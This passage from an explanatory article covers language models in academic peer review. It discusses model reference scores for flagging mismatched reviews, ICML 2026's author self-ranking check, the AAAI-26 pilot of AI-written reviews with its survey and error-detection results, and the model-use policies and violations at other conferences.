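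The position paper applies the method to public reviews from ICLR 2023 to 2025 to measure how harsh or lenient reviewers are and where mismatches concentrate. It then estimates the effect of the queries by simulation. Because the reviews are old, the simulation has to assume how reviewers would respond, which is the hardest thing to predict. They might correct the score, ignore the query or make their criticisms harsher to fit the score. ICLR 2025 sent reviewers automated feedback in a study of more than 20,000 reviews, which gives a partial guide. According to Baumann and colleagues, 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews.

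An advantage of this method is that the model doesn't need to judge the paper, but for the same reason it can't catch a reviewer whose score matches mistaken reasons. If the proof is correct, the second reviewer's 3 is still consistent with the reasons given. Much of the disagreement between reviewers may come from such mistakes or from real differences in taste, and a reference score wouldn't reduce it.

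Score compression is a bigger problem here than score inflation. If the model's reference scores are all two points too high, the program can subtract two from each. But if nearly all of them lie between 5 and 6, reviewers who give a 1 or a 10 will get a query however good their reasons are. The queries would push reviewers towards the middle of the scale and make their scores less informative.

The reference scores could also be fairer to some fields than others. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) studied model scores for papers, not for reviewers' reasons. Applying the same correction to every paper did not remove the differences between research domains, and the gap between model and human scores varied with how many formulas a paper contained. Showing the model past papers and telling it to score lower brought its mean closer to the human mean but made its ranking worse.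 A conference using reference scores would need to check each field separately.

ICML 2026 checks reviews using people's comparisons instead of a model's scores. Under its self-ranking policy, authors with several submissions rank them from best to worst. ICML bases the policy on the Isotonic Mechanism, which changes the review scores just enough to agree with the author's ranking. If an author ranks paper A above paper B but reviewers give them 5 and 6, both become 5.5. A large adjustment suggests that something may be wrong with a review. Authors usually know their own papers best, and the theory behind the mechanism implies that they do best by ranking honestly. The check can't help with authors who submit only one paper.

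### The AAAI-26 pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest live trial of model reviewing, which used neither scores nor rankings. AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, added one labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could search the web for related work and run code to check the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

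The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and they didn't replace any human reviewers. Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase. Senior committee members and area chairs could read both the human and AI reviews before choosing which papers went on to the second phase, so an AI review could influence a decision through its arguments. In 13.8% of survey responses, reviewers and other committee members agreed that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and in 55.6% they disagreed.

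The survey drew 5,834 responses, some of them from authors. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, for identifying technical errors. People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from a model, so the ratings may partly reflect their attitudes to AI.

Their most common written complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. An overall score and a choice between two sound papers both depend heavily on these qualities, so AAAI probably left out the least reliable part of a model's judgement.

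Biswas and colleagues found the same weakness when they planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The system's final reviews caught 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the significance errors. A one-prompt reviewer caught 61% and 26%, respectively. The system's significance stage had found 53% of the significance errors, so the system dropped some of them when it compiled the final review.

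### What other conferences allow

ICML 2026 limited the use of language models in judging papers more than AAAI did. Under its strict policy, reviewers could not use them at all. ICML's *LLM Policy* for permissive reviewing let reviewers use a model only to understand a paper or polish their own text, not to assess the paper's quality or list its strengths and weaknesses.

A ban on using models to write reviews is hard to enforce. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by reviewers who had agreed not to use a model but did so anyway. A person checked every case. ICML rejected 497 submissions because an author nominated to review in return for the submission was one of these reviewers.

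Model scores can enter a conference without any official decision to use them. A detector classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as written by AI. On 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, Baumann and colleagues found that the average human score predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average AI score. Part of this gap must arise because most papers had more human reviews to average than AI ones.

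Other conferences are testing AI assistance without using model scores in decisions. For each paper, NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment* randomly assigns each participating reviewer to work without a model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. EMNLP 2026 shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviews, and asks them how accurate and relevant the AI reviews are. The quantum information conference QIP, in its *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it, but holds them responsible for every score.

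In 2027, AAAI plans to check scores in a way that resembles the ICML calibration proposal, but with people doing the checking. The check is meant to catch researchers who review each other's papers and might trade high scores. AAAI (2026) says its assignment program will avoid most such pairs, and its program committee will audit the remaining pairs' reviews for unusual or unsupported scores.
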